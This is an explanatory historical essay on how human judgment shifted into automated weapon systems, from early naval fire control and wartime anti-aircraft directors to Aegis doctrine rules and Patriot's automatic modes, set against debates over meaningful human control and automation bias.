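# How step-by-step weapon automation moved human judgment: fire control, Aegis, Patriot and the lesson for AI agents

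## What does it mean for human judgment to move inside a weapon system?

Air defence systems find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. They are among the oldest weapons in which machines make some of the decisions. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate them. In the Second World War, naval gunners still kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand. As aircraft got faster and missiles arrived, people had less time to react, so armed forces gave machines one task after another, starting with aiming calculations and ending, in some modes, with firing. Two American systems matter most in this history: Aegis, which the US Navy carries on its ships, and Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984.

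Governments meanwhile kept promising that a person would decide. In a 2013 House of Commons debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, a British minister repeated the pledge that weapons would always be under human control. The minister acknowledged that a few defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, but said that a person always set the parameters of that mode.

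Both statements can be true because setting parameters in the morning is a different decision from judging in the afternoon that a particular aircraft is hostile. An operator can sit at the same console, under the same rule that a human decides, even after the judgment that determines whether a missile is fired has moved into software that engineers wrote years earlier, or into a habit of agreeing with the screen. To see where the judgment went, we have to break an attack into its steps.

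### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the whole act of attacking one target, from the decision to fire until impact or abort. A good deal happens before that decision. The full sequence runs roughly like this:

1. Detect: the radar picks up an object.
2. Track: the system opens a running record of the object's position, speed, height and course. This record is the "track", and from here on the crew mostly deals with the track and not with the object.
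3. Classify: what kind of thing is it? An aircraft, say, or a ballistic missile.
4. Identify: whose is it? Friendly, hostile or unknown. One aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically.
5. Rank the threat: which track is the most dangerous?
6. Assign a weapon: which launcher should take it?
7. Authorise: shoot or not?
8. Launch.
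9. Abort: call off the missile while it is still in the air.

The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists most of these as functions of a single Patriot battery. Four of the manual's six possible target identities are kinds of friend ("friend", "true friend", "assumed friend" and "special friend"), which suggests how uncertain step 4 can be.

Some of these steps suit a computer better than others. The review *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) treats weapon assignment as a well-studied optimisation problem of finding the best pairing of launchers and threats. That problem is hard, but it is mathematical. Ranking threats is less clear-cut because it depends on both what an aircraft could do and what its pilot intends. Intent has to be inferred from indirect signs such as heading, height, speed and radar emissions, and the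 review describes that assessment as often very subjective. Ranking threats therefore involves guessing what another person intends, and whoever writes the ranking rule makes part of that guess in advance for every pilot the system will meet.

No single person ever performed all nine steps, either. Roux and van Vuuren describe a chain of operators in which one works the sensor, another manages the overall air picture, a third controls fire and a fourth commands the gun or launcher. The fire control operator works from a picture that colleagues have already filtered, and automation changes who or what does that filtering.

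### Sixty seconds, three ways

The usual vocabulary for all this comes from control engineering. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with Patriot and other air defence systems. Under manual control, people do most or all of the task. A person "in the loop" keeps selected key functions and makes all or most of the decisions; for weapons this normally means that nothing fires without that person's approval. A person "on the loop" sets goals, watches, and steps in when necessary. Hawley treats "supervisory control" as another name for this last arrangement. (Usage varies. Bode and Watts put a person who approves a target that the machine has picked *on* the loop. Here that person is in it.)

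Operators can switch Patriot between the two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires by its own rules unless a person stops it. The US Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes the same choice for evaluating targets as well as for deciding to engage them.

Suppose a track appears 60 seconds before the object would hit the site the crew is defending. If the defending missile needs 20 seconds of flight and should launch with at least 25 seconds left, the crew has 35 seconds for everything before launch. These times are illustrative, except for one veto period taken from a source.

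In manual operation, an operator notices the blip and follows it for 12 seconds. Working out what it is and whose it is takes another 13, and comparing it with other tracks and picking a launcher takes 5. That leaves only 5 seconds to decide whether to shoot, but the crew has already spent half a minute with the evidence, so any doubts have had a chance to come up.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, tracks and classifies a target and proposes an action within, say, 5 seconds. The operator then has 30 seconds to approve, six times as long as in the manual case, and nothing fires if the operator doesn't respond. But the track arrives already labeled, so the operator's question changes from "what is this?" to "do I have a reason to disagree?" If three more tracks arrive at the same moment, the operator has only 7.5 seconds for each.

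In automatic mode the computer takes the same 5 seconds, and then a veto period starts. If the operator does nothing during that period, the missile launches. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), citing an Army report, puts the veto period at 10 seconds for Patriot crews in the Iraq war, in which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. With a 10-second veto period, the missile launches with 45 seconds left. The operator then has another 20 seconds to abort it in flight, if something prompts them to consider it.

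On paper, the two Patriot modes differ sharply in what happens when the operator does nothing, but in practice the difference can blur. Bode and Watts argue that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, a required approval becomes in effect a veto with a time limit. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, writes that people in or on the loop often have only a couple of seconds to decide. The formal difference remains, since a system that requires approval still won't fire without it, but the operator thinks less before giving it. An operator who has two seconds, a label and no independent evidence will mostly say yes, so requiring a human to authorise each shot then does little more than add a short delay.

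### Meaningful human control

By the early 2010s, "human control" could plainly mean almost anything. US air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley complains that nobody ever clearly defined the requirement. Developers and users would say they had met it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

The best-known attempt to do better came from Article 36, a British campaign group, whose *Killer Robots* (2013) called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group released it on 23 April 2013, the day the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, according to the group's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The paper's immediate target was a 2011 British doctrine note that had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors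 as "only a small technical step".

Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information, including why a particular object has been identified as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people responsible must answer for the result. Article 36 considers setting the parameters of a mission clearly insufficient. A later briefing added that control has to be more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer (Article 36, 2015).

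Read strictly, the demand for a positive action rules out Patriot's automatic mode, because failing to press a halt button is not an action. The 2013 paper is somewhat less strict about existing defensive weapons. It notes the argument that ship-mounted anti-missile guns are lawful because their operators understand the sensor and limit where and for how long it runs. But it warns that without a definition of how much control is enough, users of such weapons risk gradually giving up more of it.

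The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than its definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that people began to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon, others over its critical functions, and others over each attack. The difference matters a lot for air defence, because a crew can have excellent control over a Patriot battery, in that it can switch the battery off, but very little control over what happens to one track in one minute.

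Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered a finer scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out five levels and passes judgment on each:

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really can deliberate |
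| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Patriot's automatic mode sits at level 4. It fits even better under the wording of Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), whose level 4 has the program engage the target while a human supervisor can override it and abort. Semi-automatic mode is harder to place. The 1987 manual has operators select targets from those the system has processed, which is level 2. Yet Sharkey points out that people given a ranked list tend to take the top entry unless they have time and attention to spare. An operator who always takes the top entry is working at level 3, even though the system is still in semi-automatic mode.

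The rejection of level 3 is surprising because that level covers what most people would picture as a human in the loop. The argument rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Cummings cites a laboratory study in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated directions despite contrary evidence they could have checked. That study used simple gauges and a tracking task, so the number should not be applied to a trained missile crew, but it is fairly strong evidence that an approval step does not by itself ensure that people check the machine's output.

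A serious objection to Sharkey's scale is that some attacks leave no time for deliberation. Hawley, who is wary of automatic mode, accepts that a salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that limits set beforehand on how a weapon operates and what it may target can preserve control and responsibility without live oversight. Whether they can depends largely on how clearly the targets are defined. People can probably decide in advance to fire on anything falling on a particular city from space at several times the speed of sound. But if the target is "anything that looks like a missile" and the airspace is full of friendly aircraft, the hardest judgment is left to the classification step, when the person who set the limits is no longer present.

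Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air defence systems, come down on the other side. They accept that limits on targets, places and times help, but insist that these must not outweigh what the operator can do at the moment of use. They set three conditions for that operator, who must also be able to abort:

- a working understanding of how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough understanding of the situation
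- the capacity to question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

In the 60-second case, the first condition means knowing which sorts of aircraft the software is likely to mislabel. The second means knowing whether friendly flights are due through that sector. The third means being able to check the basis for the label and act if it seems wrong. Time is not a separate condition here, as it is in Sharkey's own list, but it matters to the third because questioning a label takes time, and a ten-second veto leaves little for it. Of the three tests, this one is the most useful for reading the history that follows because it is about what a person could actually have done, regardless of the formal rules.

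### Three ways for judgment to move

Suppose a crew could meet those conditions at one time but not ten years later. This could have happened in three ways.

One is an explicit decision, in which somebody with authority records that people will no longer make a particular judgment. Under the 1987 manual, Patriot operators select their mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so a commander who writes "automatic" into those procedures has made such a decision. It may be a bad one, but the record shows who made it and when, and the next commander can reverse it.

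Judgment can also move as a side effect of a decision about something else. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut the training of Patriot crews and lowered their level of experience. From decades of work with the system, he concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew cannot tell when to step in. This decision is also on record, but it looks like a personnel decision, so nobody looking for a decision about human control would think to check it.

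The last way judgment moves is through drift in practice, without anyone deciding to move it. Operators check every recommendation in the first month, most in the sixth, and hardly any after two years in which the machine was always right. Bode describes something similar among states, whose shared ideas of how much human control is appropriate grow out of how forces design and use their weapons, usually without anyone writing them down or debating them in public. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, ask how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that control in existing systems is already limited. If practice has drifted, a standard based on it will permit the reduced human control that resulted.

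The three can overlap. A commander may explicitly choose semi-automatic mode, a training cut may weaken the human check it provides, and habit may weaken that check further. Drift is the easiest of the three to allege but the hardest to prove, because the evidence for it is partly an absence of documents. Armed forces do not publish everything, so a decision that nobody seems to have made may be recorded in a classified document. Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons or its rules of engagement (the orders that say when and against what a unit may fire).

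## What did early fire control take over from the gunner?

In 1900 a naval gunner aimed by eye at a ship a mile or two away and fired when it came into the sights. By 1945 a gunner might be loading shells into a gun that a radar and a computer pointed at an aircraft nobody in the crew could see. The change came from fire control, the equipment and procedures that work out where and when to fire so that a shell meets its target. The main history of the American side is David Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), the MIT thesis behind his book *Between Human and Machine* (2002).

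### One trigger for all the guns

A rolling ship carries its guns up and down, so gunners used to wait for the roll to bring the target into the sights, and they had to fire slightly early to allow for their own reaction time. In 1898 Percy Scott, a Royal Navy captain, changed the gearing of the gunner's handwheel and added a better telescope, so that a gunner could hold the target in view through the whole roll. Accuracy improved a great deal and depended less on a gunner's exceptional talent.

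Scott's next idea, director firing, took aiming away from the gunner altogether. One officer high above the deck sighted the target through a precision telescope and sent settings to every turret so that all the shells would converge on one point. The officer then fired the guns together, at first by sounding a buzzer in the turrets and later with an electrical trigger. This helped mainly with correcting the aim, because when all the shells land at once, an observer can see whether the splashes fall short of the target or beyond it and call out a correction.

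The turret crew still loaded the guns, and turned them until a pointer on a dial lined up with another that the director controlled. They could still aim for themselves if the director broke down. But in normal use they no longer had to look at the target, so they were less able to notice if it was the wrong one. Judgment had passed from many gunners to one officer, but not yet to a machine. This change happened openly. A US Navy board formally recommended director firing in 1905, though the Navy did not install it in a battleship's tower until 1916.

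### Machines that estimate a course

By the First World War, battleships could shoot 20,000 yards (about 18 km). A shell could take more than a minute to arrive, during which a ship at 25 knots would move over 700 yards. Officers in an armoured plotting room below decks therefore had to work out where the enemy would be, at first by marking successive ranges and bearings on a chart by hand.

The British began to mechanise the work with a special slide rule, which gave the rate at which the range was changing, and a clock that ran at that rate to show the range between measurements. But the rate itself changes, so a clock set to a fixed rate goes wrong almost at once. If two ships pass in opposite directions at 30 knots each, on parallel courses 10,000 yards apart, the range is shrinking by about 1,700 yards a minute when they are 18,000 yards from each other. Some seven minutes later, as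 they draw level, it isn't shrinking at all.

Arthur Pollen, an English businessman, designed a system that updated the rate continuously and automated most of the work. In 1913 the Admiralty chose the less automatic Dreyer table instead, which one of its own gunnery officers had designed. Mindell cites the naval historian Jon Sumida's explanation that Pollen's machine threatened gunnery officers, whose prestige rested on doing this difficult work under fire. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, less than three per cent of British shells hit. Mindell blames the Dreyer table's poor handling of a changing rate, and notes that the only British ship with a Pollen system shot best. One ship is weak evidence, but the Admiralty's own inquiry also judged the table inadequate.

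The American answer was the Ford rangekeeper, which the engineer Hannibal Ford delivered for testing the same summer. An operator cranked in a first measured range and a guess at the enemy's course and speed. The machine combined these with the firing ship's own movement to predict how the range and bearing would change. Its dials showed these predictions beside the observers' measurements. If the two diverged, either the guess was wrong or the enemy had turned, and the operator adjusted the guess until they agreed. The machine then projected the range forward by the shell's time of flight, plus an allowance for loading and for passing the order to the guns.

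Ford's device took over the arithmetic and left the operator to decide which information to believe. Ford promoted this as an advantage, saying that an attendant could exercise "a certain amount of discretion" over incoming information. The lieutenants who tested the device aboard the battleship *Texas* were gunnery officers, as its operators would be, and they reported that its value depended considerably on the operator's skill. The Navy later compared the Ford and Pollen machines aboard another battleship and found them equally accurate, but the ship's captain reported that any good man could run the Pollen, while nobody should touch the Ford without an officer present. In both navies, then, the work left to people depended partly on what the machines could do and partly on whose job was at stake.

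Over the next two decades the discretion shrank. Electric drives from General Electric let the calculating instruments turn the turrets directly, so nobody had to match pointers. In 1929 the Arma company introduced a gyroscopic device that also fired the guns. The gunnery officer still gave permission to fire by pressing the key, but the device timed the shot, delaying the signal until the ship reached the right point in its roll.

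The Mark 37 anti-aircraft system of 1939 went further. Operators only had to keep their telescopes on the target, and the computer corrected its own estimate of the target's course and speed. This saved effort, but operators no longer had to compare the computer's predictions with the observations. At first, the correction loop tended to overshoot and swing back and forth when disturbed, and the first test of a complete system failed, but the Navy eventually bought more than 800 of the systems.

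### Aiming 1,500 metres ahead

Aircraft made prediction much harder. Suppose an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and the shell needs 15 seconds to reach its height. The gun has to point at where the aircraft will be when the shell gets there:

100 m/s × 15 s = 1,500 m ahead.

Now suppose that the pilot begins a gentle turn as the gun fires, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². That is about a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, and takes a bank of only six degrees or so. Distance under constant acceleration is half the acceleration times the square of the time:

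½ × 1 m/s² × (15 s)² = 112.5 m to the side.

The shell arrives on schedule at a point more than a hundred metres from the aircraft. Nobody has made a mistake in measuring or calculating. And because the error grows with the square of the time, a shell that flies for 30 seconds misses by 450 metres. (An error in measuring speed is more forgiving. Being wrong by 1 m/s costs 15 metres after 15 seconds, and 30 metres after 30.)

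Better arithmetic can't remove this error, because the missing information is what the pilot will do next, so the designer has to assume something. The T-6 was the first anti-aircraft director, a computer that calculates where the guns should point, that the US Army bought for regular use. Its designers assumed that the target would hold a constant course, speed and height. Earl Chafee, the engineer who ran this work at the Sperry Gyroscope company, had good reason to assume this, because bombers had to fly straight and level to line up their bombsights, for as much as a minute with 1930s equipment. A pilot who swerved to spoil the gunners' aim would also spoil the bombing, which the defenders could count as a partial success.

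The assumption was sensible, but Chafee had made it, not the gun crew. Sperry's engineers had decided years in advance how an enemy pilot would behave, and everyone who used the director acted on that decision, whether they knew of it or not. The assumption held only in certain places. A battery well forward of the target would meet bombers before they had settled into their bombing run, when they were still free to turn. Sperry later revised the assumption, and its M-4 director of 1939 could handle an aircraft gliding downwards.

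The T-6 needed nine people to operate it, not counting those at the rangefinder and the guns. Most of them turned handwheels to make one dial match another. Sperry's literature called them "manual servo-mechanisms" and said the work took little skill or judgment. Mindell thinks this understated their contribution. The measurements were noisy, and a person following a jumpy needle tends to smooth out its movements and ignore readings that make no sense. Bad readings could even jam the mechanism. Sperry's next model, the T-8, replaced most of these people with motors and needed only four operators. According to Mindell, the motives were easier training and better reliability. The change may also have removed some useful filtering as a side effect.

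### Guns against flying bombs

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. The defenders soon had three new devices that together did most of what an anti-aircraft crew used to do.

The SCR-584 was an American radar that could follow an aircraft by itself once its operators had picked one out. It sent direction and height straight to the director, as FortWiki's *SCR 584* describes, and had first seen combat at Anzio in Italy that February. The M-9 director, from Bell Telephone Laboratories, did the prediction electrically. Sperry's machines had relied on metal cams, which were very slow to make because a machinist had to drill hundreds of holes in each to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The third device was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the nose of the shell that detonated the shell when it passed close to something solid. Until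 then, a crew member had set each fuze by hand to burst after a calculated time. With the last Sperry directors, the largest remaining source of error was variation in how long crews took to set the fuze and load the shell.

| Task | T-6 battery, about 1930 | SCR-584, M-9 and proximity fuze, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the target | Two people at telescopes, one at a rangefinder | Radar, once an operator has selected the target |
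| Predict its position | Mechanical computer, with people feeding values from one part to the next | Electrical computer |
| Point the gun | Gun crew matching dials | Power drives, where fitted |
| Decide when the shell bursts | Computer calculates a time, crew sets it | The fuze, in flight |
| Supply and load shells | Gun crew | Gun crew |
| Choose the target and order fire | Officer | Officer |

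The guns' results improved quickly. On the night of 15–16 June, before the new equipment was in wide use, Germany launched 244 V-1s. The defences brought down 33, and guns accounted for only 11, according to Group Captain John Alexander in the Royal Air Force's *Air and Space Power Review*. Those 11 were under five per cent of the V-1s launched. The guns then moved to the south-east coast, where in their first week they destroyed 17 per cent of the flying bombs that entered their zone, according to the encyclopedia article *SCR 584 radar*. Their share had risen to 60 per cent by 23 August and averaged 74 per cent over the final week of August, with a best day of 82 per cent. The number of shells fired for each V-1 destroyed fell from 2,500 to about 100.

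The new equipment probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. The June figure is a share of all launches, while the later ones count only bombs that came within the guns' range. The guns could also fire freely on the coast, and their crews got better with practice. Fighters and barrage balloons destroyed many bombs too. In September Duncan Sandys, who chaired the cabinet committee on the flying bombs, gave totals that the Press Association reported: 1,300 for the guns, 500 for the balloons and 1,900 for fighters, whose pilots had to catch each bomb and shoot it down.

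The V-1 also fit Chafee's assumption, since it had no pilot and held one course, speed and height. The proximity fuze made up for errors in timing the burst, but not for aiming errors that sent a shell 112 metres to one side. The same guns would have done worse against pilots who turned.

*制御技術の歴史* (2021), a Japanese essay on Mindell's book, retells the episode as two robots fighting each other, which leaves out the many people involved. When V-1s began falling on the Belgian port of Antwerp that autumn, the defence took 22,000 anti-aircraft troops from three countries, according to the history site Skylighters, and lasted 154 days. The troops sited the radars, picked out targets, hauled shells, and kept friendly aircraft clear of the guns.

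### Did people keep full control?

A person still chose the target and gave the order, so one could say that nothing essential had changed. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses roughly this test for modern weapons. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) follows the Pentagon in calling a weapon semi-autonomous if a human has selected the target or group of targets, whatever the weapon does afterwards. Every gun in this history meets that test, and so does the Mk-24 "Fido" of May 1943, a torpedo that aircraft dropped near German submarines and that found them by sound.

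Mindell also makes a stronger argument, that automatic control brought powerful machines under human intention instead of making them independent of it. About 97 of every 100 British shells fired at Jutland missed, so an officer could choose a target but had very little control over where the shells landed. Better fire control made the shells more likely to hit the target the officer had chosen.

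Officers in the plotting room of 1916 were well placed to question the machine, judged by the conditions that Bode and Watts set for modern operators. The Navy sent gunnery officers to Ford's factory to learn how the rangekeeper worked. Its dials showed them when prediction and observation disagreed, and the splashes gave them independent evidence. An anti-aircraft crew had much less time and evidence for checking the machine. By Chafee's figures, a bomber at 100 miles per hour stayed within effective range for two and a half minutes at most, and one at 250 miles per hour for one minute. If the shell took 30 seconds to arrive, its flight used up half of that minute. At night, with radar, the crew might have only another reading from the same radar to compare with the machine's estimate.

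Relying on estimates had narrowed the officer's choice, though unevenly. The rangekeeper could keep generating an enemy ship's position after smoke or fog had hidden it, so an officer could fire at a target that nobody could see. The target was then what later systems would call a track, and the officer was betting that the enemy had held course. The officer still made the decision, but could base it only on the machine's output.

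In this period, people still judged whose ship or aircraft a target was, and somebody had normally looked at it before the instruments took over. Identifying a V-1 depended mostly on how it flew and on arrangements that kept friendly aircraft out of the guns' way. People had made those arrangements deliberately and could change them the next day. The claim that people kept full control therefore holds up fairly well for choosing targets, but less well for deciding when to fire and whether to trust the estimate. Computers began to share the work of keeping and sorting tracks only after the war, and the US Navy started work on its first such system for ships in 1956.

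## How did Aegis divide decisions between crew and computer?

The Navy wanted computers to help track aircraft largely because of the mass raids off Okinawa in 1945, in which Japanese pilots crashed their planes into American ships. Work traces the automation of American air defence to those raids and to the fear of atomic bombers that followed. In the 1950s ships still tracked aircraft much as they had during the war. Sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which a ship fights, passed on radar positions by telephone, and others drew them in grease pencil on plastic boards. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), a Naval War College student thesis, warned that the information reaching a commander this way was likely to be late, wrong or hard to read.

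### The Naval Tactical Data System

In 1955 Irvin McNally, a Navy commander and radar specialist, proposed a replacement in 15 typewritten pages. According to David Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, the plan was to put computers on every major warship and link them by radio so that all the ships saw the same tracks. The system would follow 1,000 objects at once (the Navy later cut this to 250) and mark each as friendly, hostile or unidentified. It would then rank the hostile and unidentified tracks by threat and recommend a particular gun, missile system or fighter for the most dangerous ones. In early versions, operators still had to find each blip on the radar screen and enter it by hand.

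McNally and his partner, Edward Svendsen, wanted the computer to take over the plotting teams' repetitive work and leave the judgment to people. It would recommend a weapon but, in Boslaugh's words, "it would not pull the firing key".

The firing key soon moved to the new Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), though a person still pressed it. At first the missiles had their own control equipment, with operators who could track targets on separate consoles. In May 1960, before NTDS had gone to sea, one of its project officers proposed merging the two. According to Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, the change would save 7,000 pounds of equipment high up in the ship, 300 cubic feet of space, two crew members and a few seconds of reaction time. The board that chose equipment for new ships agreed, provided the extra program fitted into the existing computers. The objections Boslaugh records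 were that it wouldn't fit and that one Navy bureau was taking over another's job.

The old arrangement was wasteful, but it gave a second group of operators their own view of the target. After the merger, which was meant to save weight and space, the person with the key worked from the same tracks that the computer had used for its recommendation. As a side effect, the crew probably lost a little independent evidence about the target.

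Many officers had not wanted the data system. By late 1965, when ten American ships were using it, they had grown comfortable with it and were asking for it to do more, according to Boslaugh's *Legacy of NTDS*.

The 1961 thesis had already considered how much more a computer could do. It distinguished puzzles, which have one right answer that calculation can find, from difficulties, which have no such answer. It said computers could take over puzzles, but only if people could foresee the whole problem months in advance. Its candidates included assigning weapons, deciding to fire at ballistic missiles, and identifying aircraft. The last is an odd choice, because identifying an aircraft that doesn't answer a radio challenge is often a difficulty in this sense. The thesis added that commanders must know and approve the criteria in the program, and that human override should have a time limit,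 because hesitation could lose the time the computer had saved.

### Eighty seconds of warning

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made anti-ship missiles. Later missiles of this kind flew just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are quite close. A common approximation gives the distance in kilometres at which radar can first detect an object, with both heights in metres:

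4.12 × (√radar height + √object height)

A radar 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 metres from at most about 25 km away, since 4.12 × (√16 + √4) is 24.7. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in just over 80 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, it takes about 25 seconds.

The Phalanx gun, which the Navy began fitting to its ships around 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. It has its own radar and an effective range of roughly a mile, which the slower of those two missiles crosses in about five seconds. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, explains in the Carnegie Council's talk transcript *Army of None* (2018) that in automatic mode the gun fires by itself at any incoming object whose height, speed and radar signature match its settings. Crews don't keep this mode on in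 peacetime. Nobody could do the gun's job by hand in five seconds, so people decide only when to switch on the automatic mode. The gun's short range also limits what it can hit by mistake.

### From radar to missile

Aegis covers much longer ranges, so it can reach many more things that are not enemy missiles. The Navy's earlier missile systems, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, were developed separately and were largely disconnected from one another (Watermolen, *The shield of the fleet*, 2025). Aegis was meant to handle everything from detection to the kill. A test ship received the first development model of its radar in 1973, and the first Aegis cruiser, USS *Ticonderoga*, entered service in 1983 (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021).

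The SPY-1 radar has fixed flat panels and steers its beams electronically. It detects objects and opens tracks without anyone marking blips on a screen. It can search, follow more than 100 targets and help guide missiles at the same time. The command-and-decision element, a computer, merges data from the ship's sensors into one set of tracks and compares each track with rules the crew has entered. The weapons control system then calculates when and where a missile could intercept the target, and prepares the launch.

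Many of the missiles need a separate radar on the ship to illuminate the target at the end of their flight, and a *Ticonderoga*-class cruiser has only four of these radars. The software therefore has to schedule the shots and match missiles to targets, as Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, explains in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis* (2021).

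For the final steps, from preparing a shot to firing it, Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Keeps the track | Prepares the shot step by step and fires | Nothing fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Makes the final decision and fires | Nothing fires |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Takes a positive action to fire | Nothing fires |
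| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Watches and may intervene | The missile launches |

A crew can use different settings for different threats at the same time, such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft. How automated an Aegis ship is therefore depends on which rules are active for which tracks, not on a single mode for the whole ship.

The Fire Inhibit Switch, which works with a key, applies in all four settings. Unless the key is inserted and turned, a light shows red or stays off, and no voltage can reach the launchers, whatever commands the software sends. Turning the key makes the light green and the weapons live.

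Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia, had a crew demonstrate the settings to Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the combat information centre, kept the switch at red until the target appeared. The officer then turned it to green, the computer fired within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned it back to red. In a final run, the crew let the missile launch and then destroyed it in flight.

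Scharre concluded that the sailors had not handed their decision to the machine, even in its most automatic setting. That seems right for what Scharre saw, which was one expected target at a time. But the switch enables the ship's weapons in general, so turning it approves a particular shot only if a single track meets the rules. If twenty tracks meet them, the officer is approving whatever the rules select. In a long raid, the officer would probably have to leave the switch at green.

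### One rule and two tracks

The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Each is an if-then rule that tells the system how to treat tracks of a given description. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, lists what a statement can test:

- where the track is, including its range, bearing and height
- how it is moving, including its course and speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass
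- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water
- its recorded identity and its IFF reply.

Here is an example in plain words, with invented numbers:

> If a track is in the air, within 40 km, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and on course to pass within 2 km of the ship, and if it is not recorded as "friendly" and gives no friendly IFF reply, then engage it under Auto-Special.

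Suppose a missile heading for the ship comes over the horizon 25 km away, 4 metres above the water, at 300 metres per second, and gives no IFF reply. It meets every condition, so if the switch is at green, the computer fires within seconds. Going by the demonstration, a good crew could stop this missile manually. But if six arrived together, the crew would have about 14 seconds for each.

Now suppose an allied fighter is returning from a raid with battle damage. Its electrical system has failed, so it has no radio and cannot answer IFF. The pilot is flying at 80 metres to avoid enemy radar and heading for the nearest friendly ship at 260 metres per second. This track also meets every condition, so the computer fires at it.

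Another pilot may have reported the damaged fighter by radio a minute earlier, and someone aboard the ship may have heard. The rule ignores that report because a track has no field for it. Before the missile launches, someone has to connect the report with the right track and mark it friendly, or turn the switch to red. A crew firing manually could make the same mistake from the same screen, but the crew has to complete several steps before firing, which gives whoever heard the report more time to speak up.

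Whoever wrote the rule could add an exception for tracks coming from the direction of returning aircraft, but that would also let through an enemy missile from that direction. And if another active rule required engaging anything within 10 km, the crew would need to know which rule took precedence. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire with only human supervision. Much of their doubt came from not understanding how doctrine statements interact, and from knowing that radar sometimes shows false targets and misses real ones.

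### Is control in advance still control?

The people who write a rule like this one decide in advance that a fast, low, silent track is hostile, sometimes months before such a track appears. On an Aegis ship, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the rules before deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Only the captain may activate them or delegate that power, in written orders, to the tactical action officer. The crew therefore makes an explicit decision to move the judgment earlier.

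The Navy argues that this is a strong form of human control. Galluch told Scharre that the aim is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". The captain who approves the rules also commands the ship that uses them, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a few modes whose rules other people had written years before. Once the ship reaches its area, the crew runs the statements with the switch at red to see whether any local traffic would trigger them. After that, the statements mostly stay off. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with none active, as long as they were tested and ready.

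The case also depends on how well people judge at the moment of firing. Galluch pointed out that a watch is only ten or twelve people, who may be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats when the missiles arrive. The 1961 thesis had made much the same argument, that a computer can't make better decisions than people would with plenty of time, but can make better ones than people do under pressure. Having a person decide on the spot doesn't guarantee a good decision. The crew of an Aegis cruiser, not an automatic rule, decided to shoot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988. Work goes further than Galluch and disputes that meaningful control requires a chance to stop the weapon at every step. In Work's view, a person has made the essential decision by activating the weapon.

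But a rule covers only the situations its writers imagined, and testing narrows this gap without closing it. A trial run in the Persian Gulf would probably show that a rule would fire on the daily patrol flight, because that flight is there every day, but it wouldn't reveal the problem of the damaged fighter, which comes once. The thesis allowed automation only where people could foresee the problem in full, which they couldn't do with the damaged fighter. The group Article 36, which wants human control over each attack, would object even if the rules covered every case.

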